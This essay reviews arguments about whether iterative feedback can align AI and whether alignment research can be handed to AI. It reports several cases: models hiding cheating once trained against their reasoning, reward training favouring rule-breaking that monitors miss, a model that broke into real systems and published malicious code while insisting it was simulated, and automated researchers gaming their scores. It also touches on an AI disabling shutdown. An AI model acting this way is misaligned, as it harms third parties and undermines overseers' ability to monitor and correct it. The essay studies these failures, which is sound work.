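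Judging this model by its reasoning alone would have suggested that it was cheating less when it was cheating more. Google's researchers could tell because they also measured cheating in its solutions. The result supports Wentworth's account of how training hides problems. It is weaker evidence about RLHF, because human raters usually judge a model's answers, while this experiment applied training pressure to its reasoning. Even at the end of the run, the model mentioned almost two thirds of its cheats.

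Anthropic made a similar mistake more than once. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, it exposed about 8 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's chains of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before it acts, to the training reward. The same error affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time, although Redwood Research estimates that a few hours of checking would have revealed it. Anthropic's models seem to put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's, but Redwood Research's best guess is that this is mainly due to other training pressures rather than these accidents.

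*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) extends the worry from human raters to automatic monitors. It analyzes an agent that earns reward for finishing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose, for illustration, that the mission is worth 10 points, that the agent can finish it only by breaking a rule, and that it loses 20 points if caught. If the monitor catches one violation in five, breaking the rule earns 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6 points on average, while obeying it earns nothing. Training then favors treating the rule as an obstacle. A monitor that caught more than half of the violations would reverse the incentive, but further training can teach the agent to evade the monitor.

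*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that found the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If Wentworth is right, this result is hard to interpret, because testers would detect less cheating whether the models cheated less or hid it better.

### Not knowing what to look for

The loop can also fail when nobody is hiding anything. Wentworth imagines asking a future language model for a cheap fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The design works, he shares it online, and the world gets clean power. He never thinks to ask whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb. The model would have answered yes, but nothing in his request prompted it to mention the risk. Testing doesn't help, because a generator that runs safely in every test can still be easy to convert.

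Wentworth doubts that the obvious fix, having the AI suggest the questions, would work. He gives the example of a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder from dung, charcoal and brimstone. To the lord, this looks no more dangerous than a shaman's ceremony. One AI adviser warns him that the powder will explode, while another tells him that the ritual lets people see distant places. He lacks the background knowledge to judge between them, even if they debate each other. He could test the warning only by mixing explosives on the instructions of an AI he has no reason to trust. If he acts on malicious advice even once, he may not get another chance.

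Some problems also appear too slowly for testing to catch. Leaded gasoline made engines run more smoothly, and a short laboratory test would not have revealed what decades of exposure did to people's intelligence and aggression. Wentworth suggests that AI could likewise weaken people's judgment gradually, so that the eventual cause of extinction might be obvious even if the conditions that allowed it were not. One reader objected that the inventors of leaded gasoline knew lead was harmful and sold it for profit, which makes the example partly one of ignored warnings. The reader's alternative, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, fits Wentworth's point better.

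People who know they lack expertise usually consult experts, but they then have to tell good experts from bad ones. Wentworth expects programmers to recognize this problem in their own field and forget it in others. He compares this to readers who find a newspaper's article on their own subject full of errors but trust the rest of the paper. Someone suggested to him that a client could test whether a programmer's code works. A commenter replied that knowing what to test takes a fair amount of programming knowledge. If clients can't see when they have chosen badly, they can't improve their choices by trial and error.

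The failure Wentworth considers most fundamental comes from Paul Christiano. Someone can use trial and error to find ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but not to find ways of helping him work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano draws similar contrasts between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between raising people's reported satisfaction and giving them good lives. He expects society to optimize the measurable goal in each pair and to patch the measures as they go wrong, until the system becomes too complex for people to patch. Police forces, for example, might end up creating a false sense of security and suppressing complaints. People would gradually lose control, with no single moment at which everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

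Wentworth argues that alignment is especially exposed to this problem because engineers in other fields usually know what they want, while working that out is a central part of alignment. One commenter argued that the same problem applies to Wentworth's own approach, because researchers who write down a formal theory of human values will also get parts of it wrong and have to correct it after seeing how real systems behave. That is also iteration, and a capable AI could exploit errors in the formula just as it exploits raters' errors. Wentworth partially answers this with his earlier argument that an approximation can be good enough if it never breaks down badly, but he has not shown how to get such an approximation for human values.

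### How much feedback is enough?

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, called the opening argument structurally invalid because it treats iteration as either working or failing, whereas RLHF fixes some problems and hides others. Ngo suggested that iteration can work more or less well, with a threshold above which people survive. RLHF might push iteration past that threshold, at least if developers don't overuse it.

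Wentworth replied that he didn't deny RLHF could be part of a solution, but that companies would use something like it anyway. When customers complain and engineers file bug reports, companies will train the faults away because that is one of the few easy fixes they have. Where that is enough, he argued, alignment researchers add nothing by working on RLHF. Ngo answered that in some intermediate cases RLHF works only because people studied it in advance, or early failures lead to better methods. Wentworth considers those cases too rare to matter: "We are unlikely to hit/miss by a little bit."

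Ngo thought that even if such cases made up only 5 percent of the possibilities, they might be the best place to work, since a little extra effort changes the outcome there. He also found it odd for Wentworth to support near-certainty with a passage from Christiano, who considers the effect far less important. Ngo has the stronger argument on intermediate cases. RLHF was an easy fix for ordinary engineers partly because Christiano and other safety researchers had developed it, so the ordinary process Wentworth relies on was already using the results of alignment research.

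A case from 2026 fits both views. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The reported problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. Holding back a commercial product because of a detected problem is what the loop is supposed to achieve. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, but its release does not show whether OpenAI removed the causes of the problems or only the symptoms its tests could detect, since tests catch only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to look for.

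*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (October 2025), by Max Harms, is the most detailed attempt to imagine the loop succeeding. Harms, who had proposed training AI to be corrigible above all else, agrees with Wentworth that building a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail, but doubts that anyone can be sure of the failure. He imagines a very careful laboratory with an AI called Yunna. It can run as thousands of copies, each about as clever as a brilliant person. Yunna thinks in readable language and mostly behaves corrigibly in situations that resemble its training. Interpretability specialists study it, security experts try to break its containment, and it answers to one wise and cautious man.

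Harms groups Wentworth's failures into three and guesses the chance that each would ruin the project:

| Failure | Chance of ruin | Chance of getting past it |
|---|---|---|
| A jump in capabilities | 25% | 75% |
| Deception and hidden problems | 50% | 50% |
| Confusion about what corrigibility is and how to measure it | 70% | 30% |

If the three are independent, the chance of success is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 percent. They may well be correlated, since a laboratory careful enough to notice a sudden jump is probably also better at catching deception. The figure is a guess, but it is far from the near-certain failure that Wentworth expects.

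Harms had suggested that a roughly corrigible AI would search its own mind for schemes and report them. Wentworth objected that training can reward text that sounds like such a search, but does not directly reward the search itself. Models already pick an answer and then make up a story about how they reached it. Harms compared the AI to a student who keeps passing algebra tests. The student might be cheating or relying on shortcuts, but continued success on harder tests, on essays and under close supervision makes it increasingly likely that the student understands algebra. Harms acknowledged that motives are harder to test than abilities, especially in someone who knows they are being watched, but thought that tests still give some evidence.

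Wentworth rejected even that, repeating his view that people are usually not measuring what they think they are. He called it a coin flip whether such a measurement moves them toward the truth, and thought they would do better to ignore it. The Google run shows that a measurement can mislead, but also that a second one can expose the error. Harms's argument requires only that some independent checks of this kind work, while Wentworth's near-certainty requires almost all of them to fail.

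### The Hawaii chaff flower

*Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* addresses a more specific hope, that overseers could read an AI's thoughts and raise the alarm when it plans to harm people. Wentworth's counterexample is the Hawaii chaff flower, which went extinct because people built things nearby without thinking about it. He guesses that more than 99 percent of the extinctions humans cause happen this way. An AI might similarly remove oxygen because it makes metal rust, without ever thinking about killing people. An overseer would then have to work out the consequences of a very complicated plan with no suspicious thought to alert them.

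Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, thought this unlikely. He argued that people don't want an AI to seize power and will try to notice if it does. If they fail, the most obvious explanation is that the AI was trying to keep them from noticing, which requires it to think about them. He accepted that a powerful enough AI could ignore human resistance, as people building a house can ignore the ants, but thought this a much less likely route to disaster.

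Wentworth agreed that this was the crux and said the bar was not very high. In a dispute over a local policy, he would find the one or two officials who mattered and persuade them, while much less capable opponents might at best organize a small protest in the wrong place. He wouldn't deceive his opponents because he wouldn't need to think about them.

Shlegeris then proposed asking the AI, every five minutes if necessary, whether it was misaligned and whether people would be happy with the results of its plans. Wentworth imagined someone typing these questions into GPT-3, an early language model that predicts what text comes next. In this scenario, an interpretability expert confirms that the model is only predicting text, the expert's boss concludes that the answer is honest, and both forget that the answer has nothing to do with whether the model is safe. Wentworth expected later systems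 to fail in much the same way, because nobody knew how to train a model to look up the answer in its own internal model of the world and report it, a problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). He thought developers would gladly use a good solution.

Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, separated three cases that the argument had run together:

| What happens | What the AI knows | What might prevent it |
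|---|---|---|
| The AI causes extinction on purpose, for example to avoid shutdown | It knows and tries to hide it | Oversight and interpretability that it cannot evade |
| Extinction is a side effect that the AI foresees | It knows but does not care | A solution to ELK |
| Extinction is a side effect that the AI does not foresee | It does not know | Better foresight, by the AI or by people |

The chaff flower belongs in the last row, where the AI could have worked out the danger but was negligent. Gao noted that even an AI trying its hardest to avoid harm could not foresee some of the harms in that row, and he put those mostly outside the alignment problem. He also noticed that the middle case is unstable. If an AI knows people will shut it down once they learn what its plan involves, it has a reason to disable the shutdown or to look for plans whose effects it cannot foresee.

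Rohin Shah made a related point in Shlegeris's favor. Shah argued that while an AI runs on computers that people control, its easiest plans, such as asking for more resources, would often reveal that it was misaligned. If it avoids those plans, either it is thinking about being noticed or something in its training taught it to avoid them, and overseers have a chance to see either one happen. Shah was more sympathetic to Wentworth's view in the case of an AI loose on the internet. Donald Hobson, another commenter, doubted that a very intelligent system could overlook human extinction among the effects of removing the oxygen. Wentworth replied "Lazy data structures", referring to a programming technique in which a computer computes a value only when it is needed.

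Shlegeris's case is convincing as long as people can still switch the AI off, because then their reaction affects whether its plans succeed. But Wentworth's deeper point applies however powerful the AI is. If overseers ask the AI whether they will be happy with the outcome, it may honestly say yes without mentioning harmful effects that they will never notice. One commenter suggested rewarding a second AI for criticisms that persuade people an action is bad. This might uncover some of those effects, but the critic could also learn to make good actions look bad.

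*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents at Anthropic that bear on this dispute. They happened during security exercises in which Claude models had to retrieve a secret from a target computer. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, and they broke into real systems. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the code, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to get into a security company's database. The model kept writing that everything was a simulation, despite considerable evidence to the contrary.

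Anthropic found reckless pursuit of the task and biased reasoning, but no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the exercise. So a model can do real harm without planning to deceive anyone, a possibility Wentworth wanted overseers to take seriously. Anthropic later tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning. The monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. This resembles Wentworth's GPT-3 story, in which the overseers look for bad intentions, find none and wrongly conclude that all is well.

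The parallel with the chaff flower is limited, though. The models' task was to attack a computer, so the harm was hardly a by-product of an innocent project, and anyone who looked at the actions could have seen that they were dangerous. Anthropic's newer live monitors reliably catch such actions. The lack of concealment also does not prove that Mythos 5 believed what it wrote. When researchers replayed the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its internal activity weakly suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. By Baum's analysis, reward training would favor such reasoning, but Anthropic found that biased reasoning did not become more common over its training runs, and it could not identify a single cause.

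The incidents also show how slow trial and error can be. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. One incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic's first search missed it, and staff found it only in August. The company has since added tests for these behaviors. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation, so the test cannot show how often they would attack a real system.

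## From March 2023: AI research tools and handing alignment research to AI

If people find and fix problems this slowly, it might be better to have AI systems do the research. Jan Leike, who worked on OpenAI's alignment team, had proposed this in *alignment mvp* (2022). An MVP, or "minimal viable product", is a software term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. Leike's version would be an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. It would not need to be smarter than the best human experts or have access to the open internet. It also would not need to tell its users everything it knows, as long as it sometimes tells them something useful.

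Leike thought that alignment research was mainly short of talented people, and that automation would let organizations make progress by adding computing power instead. He also found it much easier to judge whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with one, so people could ask a model for a million ideas and keep the best. He saw the main drawback as the risk that a system able to do this work might speed up AI development even more than it sped up alignment research.

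Paul Christiano supported the idea with reservations. He considered getting good alignment research out of early AI systems about as important as doing the research directly. But he thought AI might become dangerous before it became good at alignment, and people might not recognize progress when they saw it. Some of the work might also have to happen in sequence, so adding a lot of AI labor late could not make up for a slow start.

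### Tools that miss the bottleneck

Wentworth's first post of March 2023 is about a more modest hope, that weak AI tools could help human researchers the way Google search does. He thinks such tools could help a fair amount, but that most people who want to build them have almost no experience of the hard problems. He compares them to the founders of a startup that makes products for wet-lab biologists, who handle chemicals and living samples. If none of the founders had done such work, he guesses their chance of building something really useful would be about ten times lower, even if they carefully studied their users. Without the user studies, it would be a hundred or a thousand times lower.

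He expects tool builders to solve the wrong problems, and imagines being offered four products:

- **A generator of random ideas.** Researchers already have plenty of those.
- **A better programming environment.** This is useful, but coding an experiment takes Wentworth hours to days, while working out which experiment would be worth running takes weeks to months.
- **A theorem prover.** It can show that his definitions won't support the proof he wants, but not how close they are.
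- **A model trained to turn vague concepts into mathematical definitions.** This is nearest to his real bottleneck, but he expects the training examples to be poor because the people who chose them don't know what a robust definition looks like.

Wentworth considers a twofold gain in research speed plausible and a five- to tenfold gain optimistic. These figures apply only to the rate-limiting steps of research on hard alignment problems. He expects larger gains in general coding or writing to be easier to get but less important.

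Coding has since sped up far more than that. Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026) that Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This doesn't contradict Wentworth. Suppose a researcher spends 20 days choosing an experiment and two days coding it. Coding 45 times as fast would cut the two days to about 20 minutes, but the project would still take just over 20 days instead of 22, a gain of about 10 percent. The example assumes that researchers go on choosing experiments in the same way. If running one takes almost no effort, they can try many and choose less carefully.

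One reader thought lacking experience might cut a founder's chances by 30 to 80 percent, not by 90 percent or more. The reader could think of few products that had even tripled anyone's research output. Those that helped most, such as spreadsheets and literature search, were general tools whose makers presumably weren't experts in every field that used them. Another reader defended the random ideas, arguing that a person who keeps thinking along the same lines may need a push in a new direction. Wentworth would start with tools that display what strong researchers track in their heads, such as a concrete example for each step of a mathematical argument.

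### Seven perpendicular lines

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth turns to plans in which the AI does the research itself. He begins with a comedy sketch called "The Expert". A client wants seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. At most two lines on a flat page can be mutually perpendicular, and red lines can't be green. The expert spends a minute explaining this, and the client concludes that the job is possible in principle.

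Wentworth thinks people who hand alignment research to an AI will be in the client's position, with the AI as the expert. Developers can improve the AI by training it on alignment research or letting several copies discuss the research, but he expects the client's ignorance to be the main bottleneck.

The two sides may wrongly believe they understand each other. Wentworth's example is the earlier story of a boss who trusts GPT-3's reassurances because an interpretability expert finds no deception. Wentworth expects at least 30 percent of the people who want to outsource alignment to spot that mistake, but he thinks real mistakes will be subtler.

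Wentworth thinks the sketch is also too optimistic because the client has somehow hired a real expert, which he had already argued is hard for people who lack expertise themselves. With AI, the choice is between behaviors of a model rather than between people. People who can't tell expert reasoning from confident nonsense can't reliably prompt a model for expert reasoning, or reliably reward it as raters. They also won't notice when they have failed, so they can't solve the problem by trial and error.

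Wentworth thinks better interfaces could prevent some of these mistakes. Pilots of one aircraft kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land, because its lever was next to an identical one for the wing flaps. A small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever solved the problem. A chatbot might similarly begin each answer with a reminder that its words need not match reality. But whoever designs the interface has to know which mistakes to prevent, and some ideas require so much background knowledge that no display can replace it.

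He therefore advises becoming more of an expert before outsourcing. Even incomplete knowledge usually helps, which matters because he doubts that anyone will fully understand alignment soon. But the knowledge has to be about systems much smarter than people, not about tricks that work only on today's models.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment theorist, reviewed the post for LessWrong and thought Wentworth had been uncharitable. She thought he had not fully engaged with the main reason for hope, which is that people can often understand and check an idea they could not have invented. If that were mostly false, she argued, even someone who had solved alignment could not convince others, since a wrong solution would be just as persuasive. She accepted that nobody can be sure a model trained to explain itself well on familiar questions will do so on alignment.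 She also feared that a reckless company would ask its AI for a plan and get a reckless one. But she thought a cautious developer might get some benefit by taking one step at a time, if it had strong protection against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build.

Other readers pointed out that companies often outsource thinking. Nobody at Apple could design a whole iPhone alone, but anyone can check that it makes calls and plays music. Wentworth replied that outsourcing usually works because the person in charge could have done each part of the job, or because the product is fairly standard and other experts would notice bad work. His uncle, who runs a septic business, hired a programmer to build a simple app for tracking customers. The uncle can see that the app is slow and full of bugs, but that doesn't help him choose a better programmer. A commenter suggested paying only for finished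 work that passes a test. That would help with an app whose requirements the client can state, but nobody has written such a test for alignment.

Wentworth gave a fuller answer in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (June 2024). He wrote that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find flaws that made his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Manufacturers don't fix them because buyers don't know to look for them. He expects alignment research by AI to have the same kind of flaws. He attributes the opposite view, that checking is generally easy, to Christiano and gives it almost no chance of being right. He still thinks there is a significant chance that outsourcing most alignment work will succeed.

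Rohin Shah, who had defended AI bureaucracies against Wentworth, replied that this was a different claim from the one he and Christiano make, which is that checking is easi*er* than producing, not that it is easy. Shah argued that hidden flaws in a refrigerator count against their claim only if building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing the flaws. Mark Xu, a colleague of Christiano's, agreed that Wentworth had misdescribed Christiano's view. He noted that he can tell whether a water bottle leaks without knowing how to make one, and accused Wentworth of going from "some properties are hard to check" to "all the important ones are". Wentworth answered that one hard-to-check property is enough if people's survival depends on it. His candidates include whether an AI is deceiving its makers, whether it will build another AI, and whether its concept of "human" will still match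 ours in unfamiliar situations.

Shah is right about the comparison, but it may not settle the matter. Wentworth's reply shows that checking can be a hundred times easier than producing and still be too hard for the people who have to do it. Wei Dai had made a related point in the comments on Leike's proposal, using the example of AES, a common encryption standard. He guessed that designing AES took perhaps a tenth of the effort that cryptographers had already spent learning to recognize a good system. Christiano thought there was basically no question that recognizing good encryption is easier than creating it. Both can be right, because only Dai counts the effort of learning how to check.

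In the same discussion, a commenter put numbers on the danger of choosing proposals by their appearance. Imagine that 2^200 possible texts would look like promising alignment proposals to a human reviewer, and that 2^100 of those are correct. The chance that a randomly chosen promising text is correct is

2^100 / 2^200 = 2^−100.

The selection process therefore needs another 100 bits of optimization toward the truth, and selecting more strictly for appearance can't supply them. Christiano objected that the same count applies to human authors, who still write some good proposals. Wentworth replied that people can see how they arrived at an idea and can judge that process as well as the result, whereas an AI might produce a convincing account of reasoning it never did. The calculation is a strong argument against rewarding a model for research that people like, but a weaker one against a model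 that imitates how careful researchers work.

Leike did not expect people to reject every bad proposal unaided, but he was fairly optimistic about people who had AI help in finding flaws. He and others also asked Wentworth how people who can't recognize good alignment research would recognize their own. Wentworth answered that people who study the problem become better both at solving it and at judging an AI's attempts, while most of those who hope to outsource it are trying to avoid the hard parts. This is a good reason to learn more about alignment, but it doesn't show that experts should do without AI. One supporter of automation already thought that people should do alignment research now, partly so that they could automate it well later.

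### Experiments, proofs and everything else

In *can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people should be most optimistic about automating alignment research that they can check with experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof. Judging the rest, which he calls conceptual research, depends much more on whether an argument seems right. In *video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he describes a "one-two punch" in which developers would automate the checkable research first, then use its results to help automate the conceptual research safely. For example, a reliable way to detect deception would make it easier to trust an AI's arguments about questions that no experiment can settle.

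Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, takes up the harder part in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to* (2025). The worry, which he calls "garbage-in, garbage-out," is that people who don't know how to do the research will train a model to repeat their own mistakes. Grading research may be only slightly easier than writing it. In 2021, many people could not tell whether Christiano or Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, was right about how suddenly AI would take off, although both made reasonable points. Clymer doesn't think the worry defeats the plan. He suggests training models to seek the truth as well as the best human researchers do and to report what they find, rather than to agree with their developers. Developers would still have to establish that a model that does this on questions with known answers also does it on questions without them, which is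 the gap Kosoy pointed out.

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (January 2025), Wentworth argued that plausible but wrong research is a larger danger than deliberate sabotage by the AI. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reach a similar conclusion in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that AIs doing alignment research could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments even without intending sabotage, because alignment involves many "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise. Developers might then release a misaligned system by mistake.

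### Nine copies of Claude

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to automate one of the less fuzzy problems. In weak-to-strong supervision, a weak model teaches a stronger one by showing it what the weak model considers good answers. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future AI that is smarter than they are. Researchers want the strong model to learn what its teacher was aiming at without copying its errors. They measure success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

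PGR = (result − weak score) / (best possible strong score − weak score).

If the weak model scores 60 and the strong model could score 80 with perfect training, the gap is 20 points. If the strong model actually scores 70, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5.

Two human researchers spent seven days refining four of the most promising existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, or 800 hours in total. Each had a place to run code, a forum for sharing findings, and a server that scored its ideas. They reached 0.97 and cost about $18,000. The comparison isn't quite even, since two people working eight-hour days for a week would put in only 112 hours, but at $22 an hour the copies were much cheaper than most researchers.

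The researchers had given each copy a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as interpretability or reweighting the training data. Without these, the copies quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Prescribing a fixed sequence of steps also hurt their performance badly. When free to choose their own steps, the copies ran small tests of their ideas before committing to larger experiments.

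The methods worked less well elsewhere:

| Test | Best method | Second-best method |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat task | 0.97 | Not reported separately |
| Mathematics | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Coding | 0.47 | Worse than no improvement |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system | No statistically significant gain | Not tested |

Anthropic suggests the Sonnet 4 result may reflect a simple scoring method and a trial of only one idea. It also says the copies tend to exploit features specific to the models and data they are given. That is a serious limitation for alignment, where the method has to work on a future system that nobody can test in advance.

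Some copies cheated as well. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. On a task of predicting whether code was correct, a copy ran the code against tests instead. Anthropic's researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

Anthropic concludes that many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth trying. This is evidence against Wentworth's view that better coding tools do little for the real bottleneck, at least on problems with a reliable score. But people chose the problem, defined success and recognized the cheating, so the experiment leaves his main claim about ignorant clients largely untested. Anthropic notes that it picked a problem unusually well suited to automation. It adds that if running many experiments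 can make up for taste, the main bottleneck in alignment research could become evaluating results instead of coming up with ideas.

### Where a check exists

AI research can go further in mathematics, where the checks are better. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026), OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three over a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45 percent of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check.

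For those papers, a mathematician who could not have found the proof can still learn that it is correct. Someone must make sure that the formal statement means what it should, as the false proofs by DeepMind's agents showed, but reading a statement is usually far less work than checking a long proof. Alignment researchers have checks this strong for only some of their work:

| Kind of work | Available check | What remains uncertain |
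|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems about agents or concepts | A proof-checking program | Whether the definitions describe real AI systems |
| Improving a training method | Scores on new tasks and models | Whether it will work on much more capable systems |
| Building monitors for bad behavior | Cases in which researchers planted the behavior | Whether real cases will look like the planted ones |
| Deciding whether an AI smarter than its makers is safe to release | Partial evidence from tests, plus human judgment | Whether anyone has overlooked a fatal problem |

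Wentworth's theory belongs mostly in the first row, so he may gain more from AI mathematicians than many experimental researchers do. An AI could prove new results about natural latents, and a proof checker could confirm them. Wentworth would still have to decide whether the definitions capture what people mean by a concept, and he says finding the right definitions is most of his work.
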